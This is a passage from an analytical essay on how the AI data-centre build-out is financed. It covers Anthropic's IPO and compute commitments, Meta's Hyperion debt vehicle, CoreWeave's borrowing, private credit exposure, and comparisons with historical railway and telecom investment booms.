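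The actual deals are less circular, because the developer promises to buy far more than the supplier invests. Amazon agreed in April to provide up to $15 billion on top of its $5 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Amazon's full $20 billion would cover only 18% of that minimum, so Anthropic must find at least $90 billion elsewhere. Google has invested $10 billion and in March promised another $20 billion, which together equal about 25% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google of $121.3 billion.

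Some suppliers offer credit as well as buying shares. Broadcom, which designs chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has offered financing to help it pay the rent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the potential amount at $42 billion. This is closer to what Lucent did, since Broadcom could end up lending Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

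S&P Global argues that circular deals inflate the big technology companies' earnings and concentrate risk in a few firms. On this view, part of the demand for data centres is funded by the suppliers' own investments and would disappear if they stopped investing. Defenders of the deals reply that people and businesses outside them pay for AI services, and that the developers use this revenue to pay their suppliers.

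A year or two ago Anthropic's accounts would have supported the critics. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing, so at least half of that bill had to come from investors. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue had reached $17.0 billion and its computing cost $9.9 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its operating loss after all other costs at $567 million, so customers were covering about 97% of its operating costs. Anthropic says on its IPO website that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Some of its revenue does come from companies that also invest in it, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft are customers too. But with thousands of large customers, Anthropic is very different from Jato, the start-up that bought Lucent's equipment while it had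 almost no revenue.

OpenAI is more exposed to the criticism. The Economist expected it to lose about $12 billion in 2025 on revenue of similar size, and reported that the company expected to use up another $115 billion before making a profit in 2030. S&P Global estimates OpenAI's commitments at over $1 trillion in ten years and calls its annual revenue of $20 billion "a mere 2%" of that total. The comparison is unfair because it sets ten years of spending against one year of revenue. Spread evenly over the decade, the commitments still come to five times that revenue each year.

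The reply is also stronger for computing that developers have already used than for computing they have ordered. Customers paid for most of the computing Anthropic used in the summer of 2026, but nobody knows whether those customers will want several times as much in 2030.

### Two record IPOs

SpaceX began trading on 12 June at an offer price of $135 a share, and its value soon passed $2 trillion (Cousins, 2026, *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*). In October it announced its first profit as a listed company, driven by its AI business, and was still worth around $2 trillion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

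Anthropic's prospectus gave a price range of $70 to $78. Demand was strong enough for the company to charge $83 and sell more shares than planned, and the underwriters also took up their full option to buy extra shares. The final figures, from Anthropic (2026), were:

| | Shares (million) | $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sold to the public by Anthropic | 1,103.4 | 91.58 |
| Sold to the public by existing shareholders | 23.6 | 1.96 |
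| Sold privately by Anthropic to seven companies | 313.3 | 26.00 |
| **Total** | **1,440.3** | **119.54** |

Anthropic received 98% of the money the public paid for shares in its IPO. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the other sellers were the company's seven founders, who received the remaining 2%. Anthropic sold only about 8% of the company for $117.6 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

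The seven private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, all of which make chips or sell computing. They paid the same $83 a share as the public. Part of their $26 billion replaced money that suppliers had already promised (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google paid about $10 billion, which reduced its remaining $20 billion promise by the same amount. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic put its chips to use, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion earlier and without conditions, but because the money had already been promised, the total available to it rose by about $105 billion rather than $117.6 billion.

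Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Altimeter, already a shareholder, asked for $5 billion of shares, its largest request ever. Many other people will eventually own a little of Anthropic through index funds in their retirement accounts (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

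EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%. The next day they closed at $88.91, which left anyone who had bought at the opening price down 20% and investors who had bought in the offer up 7%. If Anthropic had sold its IPO shares at $88.91, it would have raised about $6.5 billion more.

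### Shares with little say

The new shareholders have almost no control over how Anthropic spends their money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which these matter most:

- Class A, which the public bought, carries one vote a share. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.
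- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors.
- Class N, which the suppliers bought, has the same claim on profits as Class A but no general vote.

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can decide those seats even if every public shareholder opposes their choices. Amazon, with 14.6% of the company after the offering, and Google, with 13.4%, cannot vote their Class N shares. Their influence comes from their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay for its computing.

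Lazonick thinks founders and early investors now use the stock market mainly to take money out. But Anthropic's founders took out relatively little and gave up little control. They are closer to the managers of AT&T in the 1920s, who raised money from hundreds of thousands of small shareholders and kept running the company.

### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI has also filed confidential draft documents for an IPO, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

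Meanwhile, OpenAI is struggling to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had so far raised about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

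OpenAI's autumn round fits Levine's point that private money has limits, especially since Anthropic raised several times as much from the public during the same weeks. But OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, so its difficulty may have more to do with the company itself than with private investors, from whom it had raised $122 billion in March.

### $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will use the money it raises for general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure. That wording allows almost any use, but by November the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

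Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner set out the terms of the main cloud contracts:

| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
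| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | mid-2033 | As above, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |

If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's computing than it promised, it pays the difference. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on computing with Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves this out of the total because the amount isn't settled.

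Anthropic did not need the IPO to pay its bills for the coming year. At the end of September it already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what falls due in the next twelve months. With the proceeds it has about $249 billion, a little over half of what it owes by the end of 2030. Like the companies Huang and Ritter studied, it sold shares well before it needed the cash. That may have been wise, given how quickly investors lost interest in OpenAI's round.

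The rest has to come mainly from customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following year, which exclude staff pay. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter alone, so a shortfall next year looks unlikely. Later years are harder to judge. In June PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate, to justify its valuation of $965 billion. The IPO valued the company 50% higher than that.

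Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. He plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which he expects revenue to exceed nine times out of ten. The rule is sensible if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic has only a few years of sales to base them on, all during a boom.

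### Rent or construction?

Most of the money Anthropic raised from shareholders doesn't, strictly speaking, fund construction. Google, Amazon and Microsoft build the data centres and pay for them out of their own profits, loans and share sales. Anthropic starts paying once the capacity is ready.

Anthropic has begun to arrange its own data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. But its partners will find the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic will lease the computing from them, so here too somebody else has to pay for the construction first. Forlini reports that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

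The rent still repays the owner of a data centre over time, and a long contract with a tenant that has $249 billion makes it easier to borrow for the next one. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion in September, and Anthropic's minimum payments equalled 19% of it. Anthropic's IPO therefore helps construction much as a high share price does, by making lenders and builders more confident.

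Adding Anthropic's share sales to the cloud companies' spending would count some of the money twice, or even three times. In the first half of 2026 Alphabet sold shares and, probably in the same months, invested $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic can use that money to rent Google's computers, and Google can spend the rent on building more. The same $10 billion would then appear in Alphabet's share sales, Anthropic's share sales and Alphabet's capital expenditure, although it had paid for only $10 billion of computers.

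SpaceX is closer to the railroad in Levine's first phase, because it owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic. Money from its IPO can pay for data centres directly, though some will go to rockets and satellites. Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller's argument*, thinks the owners of rented infrastructure have the better business. He argues that in earlier booms the lasting profits went to companies such as the owners of mobile phone towers, because every carrier had to rent towers whichever phone sold best. But Global Crossing also owned infrastructure that others rented, and its shareholders lost everything when it had too few tenants.

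SpaceX's investors face a version of that risk with Anthropic. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026. Once it does, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, and two years' rent would equal everything SpaceX raised in its IPO. But Anthropic can give notice from early 2027, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant for chips that lose value every year.

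## Data centres built on debt: leases, special-purpose vehicles and private credit

Some of the largest new data centres belong to special-purpose vehicles rather than to the companies that will use them. Each vehicle is a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. Lenders provide most of the money, and the tenant's rent repays them. Venture funds and buyers of new shares provide very little. A growing part of the lending is private credit, which investment funds lend directly, outside banks and the public bond market.

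### Who pays for Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana is the best-documented example. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it would keep 20% of the campus and that funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion, excluding the computers. The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, estimates that chips cost $35 billion to $42 billion per gigawatt of power. At that price, chips for Hyperion's 2.064 gigawatts would cost another $72 billion to $87 billion.

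A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion for the project by selling bonds privately. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reports only about $2.5 billion of equity alongside the debt, or 8% of the total. Meta announced that the Blue Owl funds contributed $7 billion in cash, but the funds probably borrowed much of that too. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion in cash.

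The bond manager PIMCO was the largest lender. It lent about $18 billion, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation of material on the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

Meta starts paying rent in 2029. Its leases last four years, and it can renew them for up to 20 years in total. The bonds run until 2049, but Meta has committed only to the first four years' rent. That rent comes to $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year, which is less than half of what the vehicle owes.

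To make up for this, Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. In simplified form:

**Meta's payment if it leaves = guaranteed value − market value of the campus, or zero if the campus is worth more**

The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. Suppose it has fallen to $25 billion when Meta leaves in 2033, and the campus would sell for $10 billion. Meta would then pay $15 billion, giving the venture $25 billion to settle its debts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this promise set off a bidding war among lenders. Meta also took on much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, Meta pays full rent even if the buildings are late, in return for later credits, and covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

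### What appears in Meta's accounts

Meta's accounts for March 2026 put its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion, but only its own stake counts as an asset or a debt on the balance sheet:

| | $ billion | Where it appears |
|---|---:|---|
| Meta's 20% stake | 2.37 | Balance sheet |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 | Notes to the accounts |
| Money Meta still has to contribute | about 3.3 | Notes to the accounts |
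| Largest possible payment under the guarantee | about 28 | Notes to the accounts |
| **Maximum possible loss** | **45.99** | **Notes to the accounts** |

Meta would lose the whole sum only if the campus became worthless. But the sum is more than three-quarters of the $58.75 billion of long-term debt that Meta did report at the time.

Meta would have to count the vehicle's debts as its own if it controlled the decisions that most affect the vehicle's finances. Meta manages the construction and will occupy the entire campus, but it argues that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants or selling buildings if it leaves, and that it doesn't control those. Its auditor, EY, accepted the argument but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a label for especially difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) points out that another auditor might decide differently, so other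 companies can't count on copying the deal.

Meta says it chose the short leases for flexibility. The guarantee makes that flexibility less valuable, because Meta is most likely to want to leave when demand for data centres is weak, which is also when the guarantee would cost it most.

The arrangement is also expensive. The bonds pay 6.58% a year, compared with 5.44% on Meta's own long-term bonds by findvalue23's figures. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year, which Meta pays through its rent.

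### CoreWeave's loans against chips and contracts

CoreWeave rents out computers with Nvidia chips and has no advertising business to help it meet its commitments. In 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as security, and similar loans have funded much of its growth since.

Suppose the chips for one customer cost 100. CoreWeave puts in 20 and borrows 80 at 10%, repaying 25.2 a year for four years. The customer has signed a contract to pay 35 a year over the same period, and power and staff cost 8 a year. That leaves 27 a year, which covers the loan payment with 1.8 to spare. After four years the lender has been repaid in full. CoreWeave has recovered only about 7 of its 20, but it owns the old chips outright and comes out ahead if they can still earn more than 13.

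The lender's main risk is therefore that the customer stops paying, while the main risk for CoreWeave's shareholders is that old chips don't hold their value. If the customer stops paying after two years, the lender is still owed about 44 and has to rely on two-year-old chips selling for that much.

Lenders charge CoreWeave far less when a good customer's contract secures the loan. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that the company was planning a contract-backed loan at 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its ordinary bonds. It has stopped issuing unsecured debt at current rates.

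The company's third-quarter results for 2026 show why investors want so much interest:

| | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Revenue, July–September | 3.66 |
| Operating income, July–September | 0.21 |
| Interest, July–September | 0.85 |
| Debt at the end of September | 46.9 |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | 37–39 |
| Revenue expected for 2026 | 13.0–13.3 |

CoreWeave's operating income covered only a quarter of its interest. The company is spending about three times its revenue on construction and equipment, so it pays for data centres long before they earn anything. It had $132.5 billion of signed contracts at the end of September, but needs to keep raising cash until the customers pay.

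Some customers now pay early. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and expected about $9 billion more within three months (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Its customers are in effect lending money to their supplier, the reverse of the arrangement in the 1990s, when Lucent lent its customers the money to buy equipment.

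The stock market has played a small direct part. CoreWeave's IPO in March 2025 raised about $1.5 billion, roughly 3% of the debt it had 18 months later. But the listing has helped CoreWeave borrow. In the third quarter of 2026 it raised $4.2 billion from notes that convert into shares. Such notes would be hard to sell if the shares had no market price. CoreWeave also set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares.

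### A vehicle that buys chips for xAI

In October 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, arranged for a special-purpose vehicle to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. Findvalue23 puts the package at about $20 billion, with $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt. The lenders, who include Apollo and Diameter, have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other property. They expected to earn about 12.5% a year.

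In the xAI deal, the owners put in 38% of the money, compared with 8% for Hyperion, but the lenders still wanted nearly twice the interest. That makes sense, since xAI was losing money and chips lose value much faster than buildings. Nvidia supplied about $2 billion of the equity, so it partly owns a company whose main purpose is to buy its products.

### How large private credit to AI has become

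Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent AI companies over $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. They thought these loans could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Their definition of AI companies includes cloud computing and "big data" firms, so not all of the $200 billion paid for data centres. But the estimate counts direct loans and probably leaves out privately sold bonds like Hyperion's.

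The total has very likely grown since January, but private lenders don't have to publish their loans, and the best recent figures measure other kinds of debt. PIMCO counted $58 billion of bonds tied to data centres in the first part of 2026, not counting the cloud companies' own bonds. It also found that those companies had signed $822 billion of leases that were not yet on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion in February.

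In August 2026 Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR announced plans to raise $500 billion, two and a half times the January estimate, to lend to Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* notes that the firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, so the $500 billion is a target. Nvidia proposed the plan and would introduce the borrowers but, unlike Lucent, would not lend the money itself.

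### Debt that is hard to see

On 19 October Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings warned that the large cloud companies may have more AI-related debt exposure than the public can see. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that he meant deals in which a cloud company guarantees somebody else's data centre or backs a smaller AI company. Some of these commitments appear neither in the companies' accounts nor in any deal that S&P rates. Habib could not estimate their size.

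The Bank of England followed in late November. According to Reuters, its Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread.

Lenders can reply that the loans are sound, despite their complicated structure, because strong tenants have signed long contracts. PIMCO argues that claims on physical assets protect investors as technology changes, and that the big cloud companies are in much better financial shape than telecom companies were at a similar stage of their boom. PIMCO has an interest in saying so, but S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+, just below Meta's own rating. Even Habib saw no reason yet to change the cloud companies' ratings.

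The reply is convincing for Hyperion, because its lenders depend on Meta, which would have to be in serious financial trouble to break its promises. Other loans depend on a longer chain of companies. In October 2025 banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG prepared $38 billion of loans for two data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. The developer Vantage borrows the money, Oracle rents the buildings from Vantage, and OpenAI buys the computing from Oracle. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle still owes the rent, but it already has heavy debts.

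Many apparently separate loans also rely on the same few customers. A fund that has lent to ten data centres isn't well diversified if OpenAI ultimately pays for six of them.

### Who would bear the losses

If demand for AI collapsed and Meta left Hyperion, Meta's shareholders would probably lose money first, because Meta's guarantee would cover most of the fall in the value of the campus. MTS cites an analysis by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that found the guaranteed value stays above the outstanding debt. On that analysis, bondholders would lose money only if Meta couldn't pay or the conditions of the guarantee weren't met.

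Bondholders have less protection in the last four years, because the main guarantee runs from 2029 to 2045 but the last bonds fall due in 2049. If the vehicle repays its debt in equal annual instalments over the 20 years to 2049, it will still owe about $8.5 billion when the guarantee ends.

In the xAI vehicle, by contrast, the owners would lose their $7.5 billion before the lenders lost anything. At CoreWeave, shareholders would lose first, then the holders of unsecured bonds, and finally the lenders with claims on chips and contracts.

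The lenders mostly invest other people's money. PIMCO and BlackRock invest for pension funds, insurers and individuals, and private credit funds raise most of their money from similar institutions. A pension fund can therefore be exposed to Hyperion through both Meta's shares and the vehicle's bonds.

So far the typical private credit fund could absorb heavy losses on its AI loans. These make up about 5% of the average fund's lending, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so a 40% fall in their value would cost the fund 2% of its loan book. Investors also usually can't withdraw their money for several years, which makes a sudden rush to sell less likely. But only about a fifth of the funds lend to AI, so those that do must have considerably more than 5% of their lending in it on average. IEEE ComSoc's article, which relied on an AI tool for its research, cites a University of Chicago estimate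 that a severe loss of confidence in AI debt would cost lenders $60 billion to $140 billion.

### Proposals for a public guarantee

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. Critics immediately attacked the idea as a bailout in advance. According to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), OpenAI then said it had meant only that government should play its part in building industrial capacity. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and White House AI adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout.

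A public guarantee appeals to borrowers because it can lower their interest rate. If one had cut the rate on the xAI vehicle's $12.5 billion of debt from 12.5% to Hyperion's 6.58%, it would have saved about $740 million a year in interest. But taxpayers would have taken over the risk from Apollo and the other lenders.

A government could charge a fee for taking that risk. Brookings instead proposes requiring anyone who builds with public backing to offer access to all customers on fair and equal terms. It cites the American railroads, which received public land and loans with few such conditions. They later charged some isolated towns up to twice as much for a short journey as for a longer one on a route with competition, and in 1887 Congress created a regulator to stop the practice.

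## How the AI build-out compares with the earlier cases

By 2026 the AI build-out was larger, relative to the American economy, than the telecom boom of the 1990s had been at its peak. It was still much smaller than Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Here are the answers to the same five questions for each case:

| Case | Annual investment | Main sources of money | Who supplied it | What investors got back | What remained |
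|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7% of GDP in 1847 | Ordinary shares, with some loans and preference shares | Merchants, gentlemen and other private investors | Shares had fallen 66% from their peak by 1850 | A national network |
| American railroads, 1870–1890 | About 2% of GDP | Bonds, some stock, land grants | American and European savers, governments | Many defaults; bondholders often had to accept stock | A national network |
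| Telephones and electricity, 1920s | About 0.5% of GDP for electricity | Mainly shares at AT&T; bonds and shares at electric companies | Customers and other small savers | AT&T kept its dividend; the public lost 24% on Insull's securities | Networks that kept running |
| Fibre-optic networks, 1996–2002 | 1.2% of GDP in 2000 for all telecom | Bonds, loans, preferred and common shares | Funds, banks, equipment suppliers | Global Crossing's bondholders lost over 96%, its shareholders everything | Cables that took years to fill |
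| Venture capital, 2015 | 0.2% of GDP for older start-ups | Private share sales | Pension funds, hedge funds, mutual funds | A few huge gains and many losses | Software companies, few factories |
| AI, 2026 | 1.8% of American GDP | Profits, then debt; few new shares | Cloud companies, bond funds, private lenders, suppliers | Too early to say | Too early to say |

The biggest difference in funding is the cloud companies' profits. American railroads got only 2% of their money from retained profits in the 1880s. A new British line had no profits until trains ran, so a promoter in 1845 could not build without subscribers. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a forecast that the largest cloud companies can still just about pay for their own capital expenditure. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, includes Oracle among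 five companies and expects their capital expenditure to exceed $800 billion, more than their combined operating cash flow. On either forecast, the companies' existing businesses bring in enough to cover most of the construction, so Amazon could still build without outside investors, though more slowly.

Even in Britain, ordinary shares were the main source of railway money for only one generation. They made up 62% of railway capital in 1850 and 40% in 1875, according to official figures in Odlyzko (2024), *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*. In 1850 they paid an average dividend of 1.83%, while railway bonds and preference shares paid about 5% with almost no defaults. Investors came to prefer the bonds and preference shares, and ordinary shares supplied only 21% of new railway capital in the 1860s. Yet Britain had another railway boom that decade, which cost about as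 much as the one in the 1840s and added roughly 5,000 miles of line, so a country can evidently have a huge building boom while its investors distrust the builders' ordinary shares.

### Investment as a share of GDP

In their January paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the AI boom was "not particularly large by historical standards". Their figures were for mid-2025, when American spending on data centres and chip factories came to about 1% of GDP. During the dot-com boom of the 1990s, spending on information equipment and software rose by twice as much. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were each more than five times as large as the AI boom.

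Spending has grown a great deal since then. Measuring its current size requires separating American spending from worldwide spending, because the cloud companies report one figure for all countries. Dividing that figure by American GDP makes the American boom look bigger than it is. The table below uses 2026 GDP forecasts of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $128 trillion for the world, from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

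| What the figure covers | $ billion a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| **In the United States** | | **American GDP** |
| AI investment in 2026, by Goldman Sachs's estimate | 581 | 1.8% |
| Computers, telecom equipment and data-centre buildings, above their usual level | about 390 | 1.2% |
| **Worldwide** | | **World GDP** |
| Four cloud companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 | 720–740 | 0.6% |
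| Six companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter, at an annual rate | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| AI investment in 2026, by Goldman Sachs's estimate | about 1,150 | 0.9% |

The $581 billion comes from Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026), and the percentages from Goldman Sachs itself. The lower American figure is based on Klein (2026), *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, which reports that these kinds of spending reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The 1.2-point difference is only a rough measure of AI spending, because it leaves out data centres that companies would have built anyway and includes some ordinary office computers. Epoch AI, a research group that also counts computer spending above its earlier trend, warns that businesses may have cut other computer purchases at the same time.

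The American AI boom is now roughly as large as the dot-com boom, as Aldasoro and colleagues measured it, by Goldman's estimate, and a little over half as large by Klein's. "Modest" doesn't describe either estimate very well, although the Japanese and Australian booms were at least three times as large as Goldman's figure. The AI boom looks smaller worldwide because other countries have hardly joined in. Computer investment in Canada and Britain was still below its 2022 peak earlier in 2026, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas.

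The figures for older booms need the same care, since some are averages and others are for single years. Van Nieuwerburgh puts American railroad investment at an average of 2.2% of GDP from 1870 to 1890, as 许超 (Xu Chao) reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. His averages for other booms are 1.1% each for the interstate highways and the internet and fibre boom, 0.66% for canals and 0.5% for electrification. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) gives a peak of 1.2% for telecom in 2000.

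The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky put American railroad spending much higher, at 6% of GDP, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Roberts's *AI and the railway mania* repeats the number without a source. A peak year can easily exceed a 20-year average, but 6% would be nearly three times that average. Ulmer's figures for the 1880s, roughly 2%, support the lower estimate. AI spending is therefore probably no longer small compared with spending on the American railroads, although it would be fair to call it small compared with spending on Britain's railways in 1847.

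Van Nieuwerburgh expects $10.3 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, which would exceed every earlier American infrastructure boom he considers. A later version of his paper lowers the total to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). That would be about 3.2% of GDP. His result changes little if the economy grows faster, but depends much more on whether companies complete the 183 gigawatts of data centres he expects by 2032. If Goldman is right that spending was below 2% of GDP in 2026, the remaining six years would have to exceed 4% on average to match his original 3.63%. Goldman expects only 2.8% in 2028.

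The speed of the increase may matter as much as its size. Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, points out that spending that rises this quickly can also fall quickly. He expects the cloud companies' spending to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or 0.85 percentage points a year. Housing investment rose by 0.5 points a year in the fastest part of the boom before the 2008 crisis, and telecom investment by about 0.15. Slok's AI figures appear to divide worldwide spending by American GDP, which would overstate the American increase.

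### What short-lived chips have to earn

A dollar spent on chips has to earn its money back much faster than a dollar spent on a tunnel. The annual charge is the equal sum that an asset must bring in each year, after running costs, to repay what it cost and give investors their return:

**annual charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here K is the cost, r is the annual return that investors require and n is the number of years the asset lasts. At 8%, a $100 billion asset has to bring in about $25 billion a year if it lasts five years, but only $8.4 billion if it lasts 40. In the first year of the 40-year asset, $8 billion of that income is the investors' return and the other $0.4 billion goes toward paying back the original cost.

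An AI data centre combines the two. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, of which two-thirds goes on computing equipment and one-third on buildings and power supply. The table shows the annual charge at 8% if the buildings and power supply last 40 years:

| Life of the computing equipment | Charge on equipment ($ billion) | Charge on buildings and power ($ billion) | Total, before rounding ($ billion) |
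|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | 10.6 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| 6 years | 5.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 years | 4.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

If everything on the campus lasted 40 years, the total would be $3.4 billion. If the equipment lasts only six years, the total is twice as much, and equipment accounts for more than four-fifths of it. Goldman expects $581 billion of American investment in 2026. In the six-year case, that investment would have to bring in about $100 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff, and companies would have to replace the equipment in 2032.

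Railways lasted longer than AI chips do, but they also wore out. Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), contrasts the AI build-out sharply with railways: "we aren't building century-long infrastructure." For 1857, Riddiough and Thompson used an estimate that 5.22% of a railroad's assets wore out each year, which implies an average life of about 19 years. On that basis, $100 billion of railway would have to bring in $10.4 billion a year. That is less than half the charge on five-year chips, but the gap is narrower than a comparison with 40-year assets suggests.

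Short asset lives also limit how much a country can accumulate. Suppose the economy stays the same size. If a country spends 2.2% of GDP a year on railways that last 19 years, it will have a network that cost 42% of a year's GDP after two decades. If it spends 1.8% a year on AI data centres instead, it will have buildings and power supply that cost 12% of a year's GDP, and six years' worth of equipment that cost 7%. It will have scrapped equipment that cost another 17%.

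### What would remain after a bust

British and American railways, electricity networks and fibre-optic cables all remained useful after their original investors had lost money. Some people find this reassuring about AI because they think the data centres will also remain useful to everyone else, even if today's investors are making a mistake.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI chips have useful lives of only one to three years. Railroad track from the 1880s, by contrast, was still in service in the 1920s, and the power stations of Insull's time could run for 40 or 50 years, so a new company could buy a bankrupt network cheaply and build a business on it. Kshirsagar doubts that a buyer could do the same with a bankrupt data centre, because its chips would by then be too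 old to compete with the newest ones at Google or Microsoft.

This argument is weakest on how long chips stay in use, though the evidence against it isn't strong either. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, but a longer estimate also raises its reported profit by spreading their cost over more years. xAI has agreed to lease the same chips for five years, but its promise to pay doesn't show what the chips will be worth in the fifth year. Klein reports that the leading AI chips are in short supply, which gives owners a reason to keep old ones running. A bust would end the shortage, so today's demand for old chips is little guide to how long owners would keep using them in the situation Kshirsagar has in mind.

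Fibre-optic cable laid before there was enough traffic to fill it could still be used several years later, but a chip with a six-year life that sat idle for four years would have only two left.

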